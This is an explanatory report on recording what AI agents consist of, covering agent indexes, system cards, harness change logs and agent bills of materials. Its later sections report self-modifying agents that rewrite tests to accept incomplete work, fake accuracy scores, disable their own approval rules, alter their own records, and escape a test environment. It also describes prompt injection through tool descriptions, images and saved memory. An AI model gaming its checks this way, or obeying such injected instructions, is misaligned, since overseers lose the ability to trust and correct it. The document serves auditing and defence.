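Outsiders can also compile the records themselves and file them by product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, February 2026) does this for 30 widely used agents, including Claude Code, ChatGPT Agent and Microsoft Copilot Studio. From 95 candidates, the index kept general-purpose products that could act with limited supervision and that the public could use without programming skills. Each also had to have substantial public interest or come from a major developer.

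The index has 45 fields for each product, in six categories: product overview, company and accountability, technical capabilities, autonomy and control, interaction with other systems, and safety and evaluation. Seven of the researchers filled in the fields from public documents, websites and demos. Each took particular categories rather than products, so that the same person judged a given field throughout, and at least one other researcher reviewed every entry. The researchers did not test the agents' behaviour. The companies had four weeks to correct their entries, and 23% responded, but only four of the 30 gave substantive comments.

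The researchers found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields. The gaps were concentrated in safety:

- 135 of the 240 safety fields had no public information
- 25 of the 30 products disclosed no internal safety results
- 23 of the 30 had no information about third-party testing

Safety makes up 8 of the 45 fields but accounts for 135 of the 227 blanks. Only 92 of the 1,110 entries in the other fields, or about 8%, were blank. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight safety fields, while the products of Moonshot AI and Manus had information in one each. Staufer and colleagues report in their main findings that four products have a system card for the agent itself (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use), but they count only two in one of their case studies.

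The researchers marked a field "None found" when they could find nothing public, and "None" when they had confirmed that something didn't exist. A product marked "None found" for safety testing may still have been tested. They recorded only features of the agent, not the underlying model, so a product could have an empty safety entry even if its model's developer had published a 200-page card.

An earlier edition covers the previous year. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Agent Index*, documented more systems in less detail.

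| | First index | Second index |
|---|---|---|
| Date of snapshot | 31 December 2024 | 31 December 2025 |
| Systems | 67 | 30 |
| Fields per system | 33 | 45 |
| Developer response rate | 36% | 23% |
| Systems with a public safety policy or framework | 13 (19%) | 15 (50%) |
| Systems with internal safety results | 5 (7%) | At most 5 (17%) |
| Systems with documented external safety testing | 6 (9%) | 3 (10%) |

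The higher percentages in the second index are weak evidence that disclosure improved. The first index included 18 academic projects and many specialised coding agents, while the second excluded agents that only write code and favoured large companies, which are more likely to have a safety policy. Even in this more prominent group, the share with documented external testing was about the same as in the first index.

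An index of this kind is good for comparing what companies disclose and for finding dependencies that no single company's records would show. For example, nearly all of the 30 products rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Such an index is much less useful for finding out what a particular customer is running. Casper and colleagues grouped different releases of a system, and versions built on different models, in one entry. Staufer and colleagues described the most capable version that a user could easily set up, which may have more tools than the customer's version.

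Nine of the products in the second index let users choose among models from different providers, so the product's name doesn't identify the base model. Approval rules also vary between customers. HubSpot's Breeze agents require approval for actions by default, but a business can let them act without approval when a change in its data triggers them. If one of these agents sent an improper email, an investigator could learn from its index entry that approval was available, but not whether this customer required it.

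### Generating the card with the software

Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose that software should produce the system card whenever a company builds and releases its AI system. They call the result a Hazard-Aware System Card. A build pipeline, the automated process that turns source code into a release, would produce it in these steps:

1. The pipeline collects the model version and test results from the model registry, the safeguard settings from their configuration files, and known hazards from the issue tracker.
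2. It combines them into a machine-readable file and checks the file against a fixed template, so that a missing field causes an error.
3. It signs the file cryptographically and gives it the same version label as the software release.
4. It produces a web page from the file for human readers.

Other software can then act on the card. A company could automatically block any release whose card lacks a security contact or lists a hazard with no record of whether anyone has dealt with it.

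The paper gives the example of an imaginary health chatbot. Users discover that they can get dangerous medical advice by framing their questions around celebrity wellness trends. The company gives the problem an identifier, makes a separate safety model more sensitive to such questions and adds a line to the chatbot's system prompt. The system card goes from version 1.2 to 1.3, with the hazard and both fixes in its history. The base model stays the same, so a model card would not have needed an update.

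This would prevent one kind of staleness, where engineers ship a change and nobody rewrites the document, but only for changes that go through the pipeline. The invoice agent's harness stayed at release 4 throughout its day of changes. If only a new harness release triggered a new card, the company would have ended the day with the card it had at eight in the morning. The company could document the new bank-payment tool by requiring administrators to make such changes through the pipeline too. The provider's model update would need a separate trigger, such as a regular check of the model version.

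A new card can also contain old evidence. If the pipeline copies last month's test results into today's file, the card has a current date and a valid signature, but the results may describe a different pairing of model and harness. The signature shows who issued the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether its contents are true. A reader could notice the mismatch only if each result had its own date and configuration.

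Sidhpurwala and colleagues also make the agentic architecture an optional component, partly to let vendors protect trade secrets. A card could therefore pass every check without describing how the agent operates. They have published a working prototype, but no trial of whether such cards stay accurate in a real company or help an investigator.

### The case for filing by model

The strongest practical reason to keep the model as a unit of record is that its developer can run tests that nobody else can. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic examines the model's internal workings and reports on a version trained without the usual safeguards. It also brought in outside testers such as METR. A business that uses the model through an API has no access to the weights and would struggle to do any of this. If every customer had to investigate the model independently, customers would duplicate most of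 the work and do much of it poorly.

The case is stronger because many agents rely on the same few models. Staufer and colleagues note that this lets evaluators concentrate on those models. When a shared model has a flaw, filing it under the model also gives all the affected companies one place to look for it. If each company recorded the flaw only under its own product, they might mistake a common fault for a series of unrelated ones.

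A customer cannot learn from any of this how the model will behave after the customer has changed everything around it. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 complies more often than recent Claude models with system prompts that ask it to assert things it knows to be false, when it judges the harm to be low. Every customer should know this about the model, but whether an invoice agent misleads suppliers about when they will be paid depends partly on what the company instructs it to tell them.

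The developer and the customer each lack information that the other has. Staufer and colleagues observe that HubSpot can't anticipate every use of its agents, and that a business using them can't inspect the underlying model. They warn that documentation of the model alone may give regulators and buyers false assurance. Some harness effects, such as GLM-5.3's in Codex, are large enough to justify the warning.

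It makes sense for the developer to maintain the model's record and for the customer to cite it by version and date. The invoice company could then rely on the card for information about the model's weaknesses and for results of tests that require access to the weights. If a result depends on instructions, tools or permissions, the company would compare the developer's test conditions with its own setup and repeat the test where they differ. After the 09:30 model update, it would need to review the card again and update the citation. Adding the bank-payment tool would not change the citation, but any earlier test that assumed the agent could only draft payments would no longer apply.

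## Records of the harness

A model's developer can't document the tools, instructions and payment limits that a customer adds, so the software around the model, called the harness, needs its own record. In October 2026, Gertler and colleagues proposed a standard format that divides the harness into eight components and uses five linked records to follow them from release to the end of a single run.

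### The eight components

The table applies the scheme to the invoice agent at eight in the morning, before any of the day's changes.

| Component | What it controls | In the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestration and planning | Order of steps, delegation, stopping | Checks the ledger before drafting a transfer; may start sub-agents |
| Context and memory | What the model sees and what it keeps between sessions | The email, the PDF, notes on earlier invoices |
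| Tool and action interfaces | Available actions, and how model output becomes action | Mail, ledger, transfer drafts |
| Operational knowledge | Standing instructions and procedures | Query any invoice without an order number |
| Sandboxing | Technical limits on files, networks and processes | Can connect only to the mail server and the ledger |
| Permission model | Which actions are automatic, need approval or are prohibited | Drafting is automatic; only the clerk can send money |
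| Verification, evaluation and observability | Checks on the work, and logs | Compares the total with the order; logs each tool call |
| Execution runtime and lifecycle | Retries, timeouts, checkpoints | Tries again later if the ledger is offline |

Gertler and colleagues kept a component only if it recurred across systems, corresponded to a mechanism that can fail separately, and plausibly affected capability, safety, auditability or cost.

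Sandboxing and permissions have separate entries because either can fail while the other works. A sandbox limits what the agent can reach, and permissions determine what it may do within those limits without asking. If the invoice agent uses its new bank tool to pay €900 to the wrong supplier, the sandbox has worked, but the permissions let the payment go out unreviewed. If the agent reaches the bank by another network route, the sandbox has failed, and even a strict approval rule is never triggered. An investigator couldn't tell from an entry that listed only "security controls" which of these failures was possible.

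The list is provisional. Gertler and colleagues would revise it if an important control didn't fit, if independent researchers couldn't apply it consistently, if two components couldn't be told apart, or if a shorter list gave the same coverage more clearly. They also warn against too much detail, because a record that copied every product's settings menu would make products impossible to compare. They propose a small compulsory core with optional extensions for particular fields of work.

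### Five linked records

Suppose the invoice agent starts a run at 12:50 and is still working at 13:00, when the administrator adds the bank-payment tool. The run ends at 13:20. The five records would contain the following:

1. **What ships.** The supplier describes release 4 of the harness once, with its exact version, the model it is paired with and the settings of all eight components.
2. **What may change.** The supplier lists the permitted changes and the controls on them, as described earlier. Here, an administrator may add tools but the agent may not.
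3. **The configuration at run start.** At 12:50 the harness saves a copy of its settings, or a hash of them, which is a short code that changes if the settings do. The agent has model version 3 and three tools.
4. **Material changes during the run.** The harness adds an entry for the new tool at 13:00.
5. **The state at run end.** At 13:20 the harness saves the final configuration, the outcome and any files kept as evidence.

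The run-start record is useful even for a harness that never changes during a run, because a customer's instructions or choice of model may differ from the release defaults.

The log of material changes follows the strict test described earlier, which covers the model, the configuration of the components, and the ability to undo changes. An administrator who switches off version history therefore triggers an entry, because the company may no longer be able to undo the agent's next change, even though the agent can do nothing new. Individual model outputs and tool calls don't count as material changes, so this log is much shorter than a run log.

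The entry for the bank-payment tool might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Old value | Three tools; the clerk sends every payment |
| New value | Bank-payment tool added; payments up to €1,000 are automatic, larger ones wait for the clerk |
| Requester | The administrator, by name |
| Authorisation | The finance director's written approval |
| Duration | From 13:00; still in effect when the run ended |
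| Reversal | None |

An empty field can also be informative. The provider requested the 09:30 model update, and unless the company had agreed to automatic updates, nobody at the company authorised it.

An auditor can check the records against each other by applying the logged changes to the starting configuration. If the result doesn't match the configuration at the end of the run, somebody made a change without logging it. This check misses an unlogged change that was reversed before the run ended. If the administrator had added the tool at 13:00 and removed it at 13:10, the first and last configurations would match, although the agent could have sent money for ten minutes.

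The proposal does not require an entry for changes made between runs. If the agent had been idle at 13:00, the next run-start record would have included the new tool, but none of the five records would necessarily have shown who added it. A company should therefore write the same entry for these changes.

The definition is also hard to apply to memory. Suppose the agent saves a note that one supplier's invoices never need checking. The note doesn't change the memory system's settings, so it could be classed as ordinary content, but it works like a new standing instruction. It is safer to treat such notes as material, at least when they affect checks or payments.

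### HarnessCard

Gertler and colleagues describe HarnessCard as the closest earlier format. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Language Agents*, proposed it for research papers, where readers need to know what produced a reported result. The full version has nine required fields:

- base model
- control artifacts, such as instructions and tests
- runtime policy, such as memory and retries
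- the actions available to the agent
- the arrangement of agents and reviewers
- feedback
- governance
- observability
- evaluation protocol

It also recommends listing released files and known risks.

In a review of 63 works on harnesses, He and colleagues found that governance, which includes permissions, was a main topic in 5 of 38 papers and benchmarks but in 9 of 25 engineering notes and similar documents. They selected the works themselves, so these figures don't describe the whole literature. But the figures do suggest that a researcher who relied on academic papers would often learn little about an agent's permissions.

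The formats differ mainly in timing. An author completes a HarnessCard once, at publication, so a card written for the invoice agent at 08:00 would have been out of date after 09:30. HarnessCard also puts sandboxing and permissions in one governance field. An author can describe both there, as He and colleagues do in their sample card for a coding agent, but the form doesn't require both.

HarnessCard is better for interpreting test scores. Its evaluation field covers the tasks, the number of runs, the success criteria and the treatment of variation between runs. The core that Gertler and colleagues propose has no separate field for any of these. A company that files test results under a model-harness pair would also need this information.

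Zhang and colleagues independently proposed a seven-part "Harness Card" for benchmark submissions. The card puts sandboxing under execution and permissions under governance. *Rollout Cards* (2026) preserves the records of individual research runs.

### Three changes to Claude Code

One case suggests how useful change entries would be. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three product changes, none of which affected the API.

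| Setting | Old value | New value | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort | High | Medium | 4 March to 7 April |
| Earlier reasoning in sessions idle for over an hour | Kept | Cleared | 26 March to 10 April |
| Length limits in the system prompt | No such limits | 25 words between tool calls, 100 in most final replies | 16 to 20 April |

The first two changes overlapped for 12 days, and for six days in April none of the three was in effect. Someone who used Sonnet 4.6 with the default settings therefore went through five configurations in less than seven weeks without changing models. Anthropic found the early complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and its own tests didn't initially reproduce the problems. With dated entries, users could have compared when their problems began with the date of each change.

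The entries would not have revealed the cause of every problem. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session, but a bug cleared it on every later turn. An entry written from the engineers' plan would have described the intended behaviour. Even with full access to its own code, Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

The length limits had passed several weeks of internal testing. Only a broader set of tests, run during the investigation, showed a 3% drop in performance. Change records are therefore likely to narrow a search, but investigators still need tests to determine which change caused the problem. Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

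### Agents that edit their own harness

Anthropic's engineers made those three changes, but some agents can rewrite their own tools, tests and instructions. A release snapshot of such an agent may be out of date within minutes. Gertler and colleagues describe an agent that edits a test to accept incomplete work, gives a new tool write access and then disables the approval rule for that tool. Each edit might look minor, but together they weaken the checks and expand what the agent can do. The researchers call this pattern progressive envelope degradation. It is easy to miss if every edit is logged as "self-improvement", so each entry should give the old and new values.

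The list of changeable parts matters most for these agents. *HarnessNet* (2026), a system that evolves harnesses for groups of agents, starts each agent from a template that assigns an owner to its files. The main program files are fixed, a controller owns the file that holds the agent's identity and connections, and the builder may rewrite the system prompt.

A list of this kind offers protection only if something enforces it. The self-modification prompt in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) includes an instruction not to modify tests or evaluation infrastructure, but a model can ignore it. A harness record should list this instruction under operational knowledge, and should describe the tests as protected only if file permissions or another outside control also blocks edits to them.

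There is evidence that self-editing agents often make improper changes. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) used a language model to examine the published runs of four self-improving systems and one automated research system. They counted an edit as tampering if it broke an obligation such as accurate reporting, whatever the model's intent. One example is a two-line edit that saves the accuracy score as 100% regardless of the result.

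The auditing model found tampering in all five systems, ranging from 18% of iterations in AFlow to 85% in ADAS. In HyperAgents and DGM, the two systems with the longest runs, the best final agents still carried an average of 5.2 and 3.5 tampering edits, respectively. Some of these edits dated from the first ten iterations of runs that lasted 80 to 100.

The rates are approximate because the auditor makes mistakes. On test cases with known answers, it found 75% of the tampering edits and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. At that false-alarm rate, an iteration with three harmless edits would have an 18% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.937³), which is as high as AFlow's entire rate. The harmless test edits closely resembled tampering, so ordinary edits probably cause fewer false alarms. False alarms alone could not easily explain the ADAS figure.

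Wang and colleagues could not trace which edits survived in ADAS, because its published files don't show which earlier version each new one came from. A record of material changes would provide that history. The system in *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (2026) already keeps a similar record. Whenever it adopts a new version of its harness, it saves the code and settings with an updated description, the test results and the traces of the runs. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026), a rule the agent writes for itself stays provisional until a replay or a further trial supports it, and the system can reverse it later.

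### When the system writes its own record

Gertler and colleagues want software to generate the harness description from the actual configuration, since people forget to update separate documents. *Harness Handbook* (2026) shows one way to do this. It builds a readable guide from the source code and updates it after every change to the repository. Like an automatically generated system card, the guide would miss a permission that an administrator sets outside the repository.

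Generating records automatically also risks omissions. If an agent can disable an approval rule, it may also be able to leave the change out of the record. Thirty percent of the tampering that Wang and colleagues found in DGM was in the parts that record results and versions. After OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July 2026, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

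Gertler and colleagues propose several safeguards. The log should be append-only, so nobody can alter earlier entries, and the agent should have no write access to it. Protected storage can't show that the log is complete, so the system should record each change at the point where it takes effect and regularly compare the log with an independent reading of the configuration. Numbered entries would expose deletions. The record should also state which components nobody can observe and when recording failed.

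At the invoice company, the service that enforces payment limits could write the entry whenever a limit changes, without involving the agent. This would work well for settings that the company controls. If the supplier hosts the harness, the company may be unable to read settings such as the default reasoning effort independently. In that case, it should declare them as a gap.

### Trade secrets and missing trials

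Suppliers have commercial reasons to keep their harnesses private, and Zhang and colleagues expect them to keep competing on harness design. Gertler and colleagues would let suppliers keep source code and prompts out of the public record, provided that they retain the originals of any hashed material and let authorised reviewers inspect them. A matching hash can show that two runs used the same prompt, but not whether the prompt included an instruction to skip a check. HarnessCard is less demanding and would let a supplier describe a proprietary harness in general terms and state what it has withheld.

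Retained originals are much more useful to an auditor, but someone has to secure access to them. Gertler and colleagues think pressure will most likely come from leaderboards that require disclosure for entry and institutions that require it before they buy. A small company buying invoice software may not have enough leverage to get disclosure written into its contract.

The eight components may also fit some kinds of work badly, since the evidence for them comes from coding agents. Gertler and colleagues call their wider use a hypothesis. In a partial parallel from biology, *Harness-Driven Agentic Operation of Optical Pooled Screen Analysis* (2026) describes an agent that analyses images from genetic experiments. The agent records the source of every parameter and the versions of its harness and analysis software, and it may not change quality thresholds or edit the analysis code during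 a run. But its designers chose their own format, so this doesn't test the eight-part scheme. Payments also depend on controls outside the harness, such as the bank's transfer limits, which a harness record would leave out.

Neither format has been properly tested. He et al. acknowledge that they have no studies with authors or reviewers showing which fields are sufficient or too burdensome. Gertler et al. provide a sample entry for Claude Code, compiled from public documentation, but note that the product doesn't produce the run-start, material-change or run-end records. Its logs allow only a partial reconstruction of the changes.

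Some of the necessary software exists. *Build-and-Find* (2026), a test of coding agents, saves the model identifier and hashes of the prompt and environment for every run, which is close to a run-start record. Commercial monitoring tools are further from the proposal. *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (Quessadda-Vial, 2026) compares five of them, including LangSmith and Langfuse. All five track prompt versions and trace runs, but none has a built-in way to save a fixed copy of the whole configuration. Quessadda-Vial has also written software that converts configurations from three agent frameworks into a common format, and tested it on prepared scenarios.

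## Bills of materials for agents

A harness record describes how the software around a model is set up, but it doesn't have to list every package in it. Suppose researchers find a security flaw in the library that the invoice agent uses to decode images in PDFs. To find out quickly which of its systems contain that library, the company would usually search a software bill of materials (SBOM). The NSA (2026), a US intelligence agency that helped write the official guidance, describes an SBOM as a nested inventory, or "list of ingredients".

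### How an SBOM works

Each entry in an SBOM describes one component. It gives the component's name, version and supplier, the other components it depends on, and a hash, which lets anyone check that an installed file is the listed one. A small part of the list for the invoice agent might look like this:

| Component | Version | Supplier | Hash | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice harness | 4 | Harness supplier | 9c41… | PDF reader, mail client |
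| PDF reader | 2.8 | Open-source project | 17be… | Image decoder |
| Image decoder | 1.3 | Open-source project | e05a… | None |
| Mail client | 6.1 | Software company | 42d7… | None |

If the flaw affects versions of the image decoder before 1.4, the company can search for it in three steps:

1. Find every entry for the image decoder with a version below 1.4.
2. Find the components that depend on it, here the PDF reader, and then the components that depend on those.
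3. Stop at the top of each chain, which gives the affected systems, here the invoice harness.

The company's engineers may never have heard of the decoder, because it came with the PDF reader. With consistent identifiers, software can run the same search across thousands of systems at once.

A match shows only that the product contains the flawed component. *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (Radanliev, Maple et al., 2026) cites an estimate that about 95% of the vulnerabilities in listed components can't be exploited in the finished product. A supplier can therefore add a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement to indicate whether a particular flaw is exploitable in its product.

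Parts missing from the list are harder to notice. When Radanliev and colleagues scanned one project directly, they found a vulnerability in version 2.7.1 of the PyTorch library. A scan of the project's SBOM found none, because the two methods detected different sets of packages.

### AI in the standard formats

An AI bill of materials, or AIBOM, adds models and data to the list of software components. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, supported this in 2023 on the grounds that AI is software.

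Both main SBOM formats can now record AI components. SPDX 3.0 has one profile for AI models and another for datasets. A model's entry can include its type, hyperparameters, performance metrics and known limitations, and can link to its training and test data. CycloneDX has had a component type for machine-learning models since version 1.5, and an entry of this type can contain a model card.

Governments have since worked on what such a list should contain. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, and its G7 partners first published a concept paper, *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in June 2025. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) then worked on a set of minimum elements from August 2025 to February 2026 and released it in May 2026. TechInformed's *CISA G7 partners outline minimum AI SBOM elements* lists seven clusters: metadata,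 system-level properties, models, datasets, infrastructure, security, and performance indicators.

Some of the elements, such as hashes, licences and dependencies, come from ordinary SBOMs. The AI-specific ones include a model's lineage and training, the origin and sensitivity of its datasets, and protections against prompt injection, according to a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *US CISA G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026). The working group's elements are recommendations that supplement an ordinary SBOM. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, expects them to change as AI develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

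The general baseline also changed in July 2026, when CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) replaced a version from 2021. CISA wrote it with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from other countries. The guidance now extends to AI systems and online services, and the minimum fields now include hashes, licences and the context in which a tool generated the list. The context matters because a list made from source code can differ from what is running.

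### Parts that are not packages

None of the G7's seven clusters is devoted to an agent's tools, instructions or memory. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, identifies three kinds of component that ordinary SBOMs miss:

- models, whose version numbers don't fully describe their behaviour
- prompts and initial memory, which don't belong to any software package
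- tool servers, which can add instructions to what the model reads

Two invoice agents could have the same packages, and therefore identical SBOMs, even if one were instructed to query any invoice without an order number and the other to pay it.

Remote tools are a problem because the company doesn't have their code. It can hash the files of a harness on its own computers, but the supplier may run the ledger tool on a server elsewhere. This matters more as agents use more tools that act on the world. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites an analysis of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, in which their share of usage rose from 27% to 65%.

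A company may also struggle to find all its tool servers. Users declare them in configuration files, some in the user's profile and others in the folders of individual projects. The detector in *Detecting Shadow AI* reads only the profile files, so it misses servers declared in project folders. An inventory built with the same method would omit them too.

### Tools that change after approval

Suppose the finance team approves the ledger tool in March. The tool's description says that the tool looks up an order by number. In June, the supplier adds an instruction to the description to include the payee's bank details in every query. The model reads this instruction the next time the harness loads the tool list. The company has installed nothing new, so its entry for the ledger tool has the same name, version and hash as in March.

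Whether the company could notice depends on what it has hashed:

| Change after approval | Version in the company's list | Hash of the installed package | Hash of the tool's description and inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company installs a new release | Changes | Changes | May change |
| The remote supplier rewrites the description | Can stay the same | Stays the same | Changes |
| The remote supplier changes only the code behind the description | Can stay the same | Stays the same | Stays the same |

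A hash of the tool's description would reveal the June change only if the harness recomputed it whenever it loaded the tool and compared it with the approved hash. If the supplier began passing every query to an advertiser without changing the description, the hashes would still match. The company would need access to the supplier's change records to find out.

*OpenAgenet* (2026), a proposed infrastructure for networks of agents, stores a tool server's description of itself separately from the network's verification of what the server published. Each tool's entry includes the server, the package version and a hash of the content, so two tools called "search" from different suppliers can't be confused. The entry also gives an approver a fixed version to refer to. For a remote tool, though, the published content may not include the code that runs.

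### The Agent Bill of Materials

Chu proposes an Agent Bill of Materials (ABOM) with fields for the missing components:

| Part of the agent | Fields |
|---|---|
| Model | Name and provider, version, hash or provider's certificate, fine-tuning data, alignment method |
| Prompt and memory | Hash and origin of the system prompt, hash of the initial memory |
| Tools and tool servers | Name, version, hash, permissions, signature, date of last security review |
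| Software packages | Name, version, licence, known vulnerabilities |

CycloneDX has equivalents for the names and versions of models and tools, but Chu finds none for the prompt fields or the tool permissions.

Customers can't hash the weights of a closed model such as Claude, so Chu proposes that the provider issue a certificate tying the model's name to a specific version of its online service, much as a website's certificate ties a domain name to a key. Customers would have to trust the provider to issue a new certificate whenever it changed the model.

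An ABOM must include a hash of the system prompt, but a hash of the memory is optional. This seems like a mistake for agents that learn from their work. If the invoice agent has saved a note saying never to check one supplier's invoices, its ABOM could be identical to that of an agent without the note. Even the optional hash covers only the memory at the start, so it would not reflect a note saved later.

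Chu provides a schema, a validator and 12 unit tests, but no tool to generate an ABOM from a real agent. The validator can reject a file with no prompt hash, but it can't check whether a hash matches the prompt the agent is using.

### Deriving the list from source code

AgentFlow avoids manual entries by working from the agent's source code. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTFLOW*, give the example of a research agent that can search the web and hand work to a second agent, which can send email with approval. The link between the research agent and the email tool isn't an ordinary function call, so conventional software analysis can miss it. AgentFlow finds such links in four steps:

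1. It looks for 143 constructs from five agent frameworks, such as the commands that create an agent or register a tool.
2. It traces each name back to its definition, so that the email tool in an agent's tool list leads to the tool itself and its approval setting.
3. It builds three graphs, which show the parts that belong to each agent, where control can pass, and where data can flow.
4. It produces the bill of materials by listing every pair (a, x), where a is an agent and x is a prompt, model, tool, memory store or other agent that the first graph connects to a.

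Wang and colleagues compared AgentFlow with three existing generators on 100 Python projects, 20 from each framework.

| Generator | Projects analysed | Agents found | All components | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFlow | 98 | 784 | 2,295 | 1,008 |
| Drako | 100 | 141 | 971 | 107 |
| Trusera | 100 | 0 | 3,615 | 0 |
| Cisco | 100 | 17 | 141 | 22 |

Trusera listed the most components, but its output doesn't show which agent uses which model. None of Drako's 107 relationships connects an agent to its parts either. AgentFlow's output is the most useful of the four for tracing a flawed tool to the agents that can call it. However, the comparison is based on counts, so a generator that listed parts wrongly could also score well.

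Another test gives a rough idea of AgentFlow's accuracy. The researchers used it to search 5,399 projects for agents in which a prompt could influence a sensitive tool, such as one that sends messages or runs commands. It flagged 238. Two of the researchers checked 100 of its reports by hand and confirmed 73. In 25 of the other 27, the path from prompt to tool existed, but the tool was less dangerous than AgentFlow had assumed. They also checked 100 agents that had privileged tools but no report, and found nine missed risks, some of them in agents that attached their tools while running.

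This last weakness would affect the invoice agent, whose administrator added the bank-payment tool at 13:00 without changing the source code. AgentFlow also works only on Python programs built with one of the five frameworks, which excludes finished products such as Claude Code. Because the model's output determines the agent's actions at run time, AgentFlow lists every path the program allows. It includes an email tool whether the agent uses it daily or never.

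### What a tool tells the model about itself

Of these formats, the Semantic MCP-BOM deals most directly with the ledger tool's new sentence. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (Hao and Tan, 2026) presents it as a format for servers that use the Model Context Protocol. An entry includes each tool's description and inputs, and marks inputs that an attacker could abuse, such as the recipient of a message. It also records whether the tool supplies sensitive data or can send data out, and what validation and logging the server has. The paper suggests comparing entries after each server update to find changes in the descriptions, but doesn't test this on real updates.

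Instead they built servers for email, documents and cryptocurrency, each in a flawed and a hardened version. They then checked the bill of materials for four kinds of flaw:

- instructions in a tool's description that act as policy, such as "always send to" a given address
- risky inputs with no restrictions
- missing audit logs
- no validation on the server

Twelve of the 24 checks involved real flaws. Lists with only component names or only the tools' input formats revealed none of them. This was partly by design, since the checks rely on fields those lists lack. The full record revealed all 12 but also produced nine false alarms, for a precision of 12/21 = 0.57 and an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.73. That is only slightly better than treating every server as flawed, which would have given an F1 score of 0.67.

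Hao and Tan also calculate a risk score from the entries:

residual risk = exposure × (1 − control coverage)

Exposure is a weighted count of the sensitive things a server can do, and control coverage is the share of them with safeguards. For the email server, hardening raised coverage from 0.25 to 0.70, which cut the residual risk from 14 × 0.75 = 10.5 to 14 × 0.30 = 4.2. Residual risk fell for all three servers, but it depends on weights that Hao and Tan chose by hand.

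A lower risk score did not always mean a lower attack success rate. Hardening the document server cut its residual risk score from 15.75 to 5.40, yet the success rate of attacks on it rose from 8.3% to 25%. With only 36 runs, the rise could be chance, but it is still a reason not to treat a better entry as proof of safer behaviour. On the other two servers, attacks succeeded less often after hardening.

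Two further flaws can't be established from the parts list. In one test, Hao and Tan hid an attacker's address in an image. With the flawed server, the agent sent a message to that address in all five runs. With the hardened server, it still read the image and sent a message every time, but never to the attacker. A parts list can show that an agent has an image reader and a messaging tool, but Hao and Tan needed a record of the run to show that text from the image had become the message's recipient.

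### Adding evidence from the run

An inventory can include runtime evidence by listing what a program loads while it runs. Radanliev and colleagues do this in their "agentic AIBOM", though the name is misleading here. Its "agents" are rule-based modules that monitor a computing job, and the jobs in their tests are statistical analyses that involve no AI agent.

The system lists the installed software when a job starts, after the job loads its dependencies, and just before the job writes its output. It merges the three lists and computes one hash over the merged list, the script, the settings and the output. If anyone later alters the output, the hash no longer matches. Another module checks whether the job ran any vulnerable code and uses the finding to write the VEX statement.

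Radanliev and colleagues tested whether someone could use the record to repeat a job. They reran jobs and compared the results with the originals, using three established reproducibility tools for comparison. The table gives the percentage that matched.

| Method | Identical output files | Output equal within a small tolerance | Software environment | Vulnerability statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
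| Agentic AIBOM | 96.4 | 98.6 | 100 | 100 |
| ReproZip | 72.1 | 89.3 | 94.7 | Not applicable |
| SciUnit | 68.5 | 91.2 | 71.4 | Not applicable |
| ProvStore | 22.6 | 57.8 | 18.3 | Not applicable |

The module that monitors running jobs added about 4% to processor use. When the researchers switched it off, the system missed packages that loaded late. This result supports adding a runtime layer even for conventional software.

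The percentages are hard to interpret because the results tables don't give the number of reruns behind them. The paper also describes three workloads in its benchmark but five in its limitations. More importantly, the figures come from statistical jobs, which should produce the same result whenever the software and data are the same. An AI agent's behaviour varies between runs, so the figures don't show how well an AIBOM would let someone reproduce it.

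Agent-BOM, which is separate from Chu's similarly named format, goes further and records the agent's steps. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, define it as a graph:

B = (A, V, E, α)

Here A is the set of agents, V the set of nodes, E the set of directed links between nodes, and α a function that attaches security information to nodes and links, such as whether a source is trusted or a user has confirmed an action. The nodes are in two layers:

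- The static capability layer contains what exists before a run, such as models, prompts, tools, code and long-term memory.
- The runtime layer contains what happens during it, namely outside inputs, goals, context, reasoning, decisions, actions and observations.

Some links stay within a layer, such as one from an agent to its model or from a decision to an action. Others join the two layers, such as when an action invokes a tool or writes to memory. Still others connect agents to each other, so an investigator could follow a job from the invoice agent to its sub-agent.

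An auditor searches the graph with a rule in four parts, written ⟨v_entry, P_back, P_fwd, C⟩. Suppose the invoice agent has paid a fraudster. The auditor could start at the call to the bank-payment tool (v_entry) and trace the links back through the decision and context to an email with false bank details (P_back). Tracing forward (P_fwd) leads to the bank's confirmation. The path counts as a violation if it meets the conditions (C), for example that the instruction came from an untrusted source and money left the account.

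Li and colleagues built a plugin for OpenClaw, an open agent system, and ran it with GPT-5. They staged four attack scenarios covering the ten risks in a standard list from the security organisation OWASP. In one, the attacker sent a command to delete the agent's workspace, disguised as a maintenance rule, and the agent saved it to memory. The agent later retrieved the rule and deleted the workspace. The graph connected the deletion to the saved memory and to the attacker's original message.

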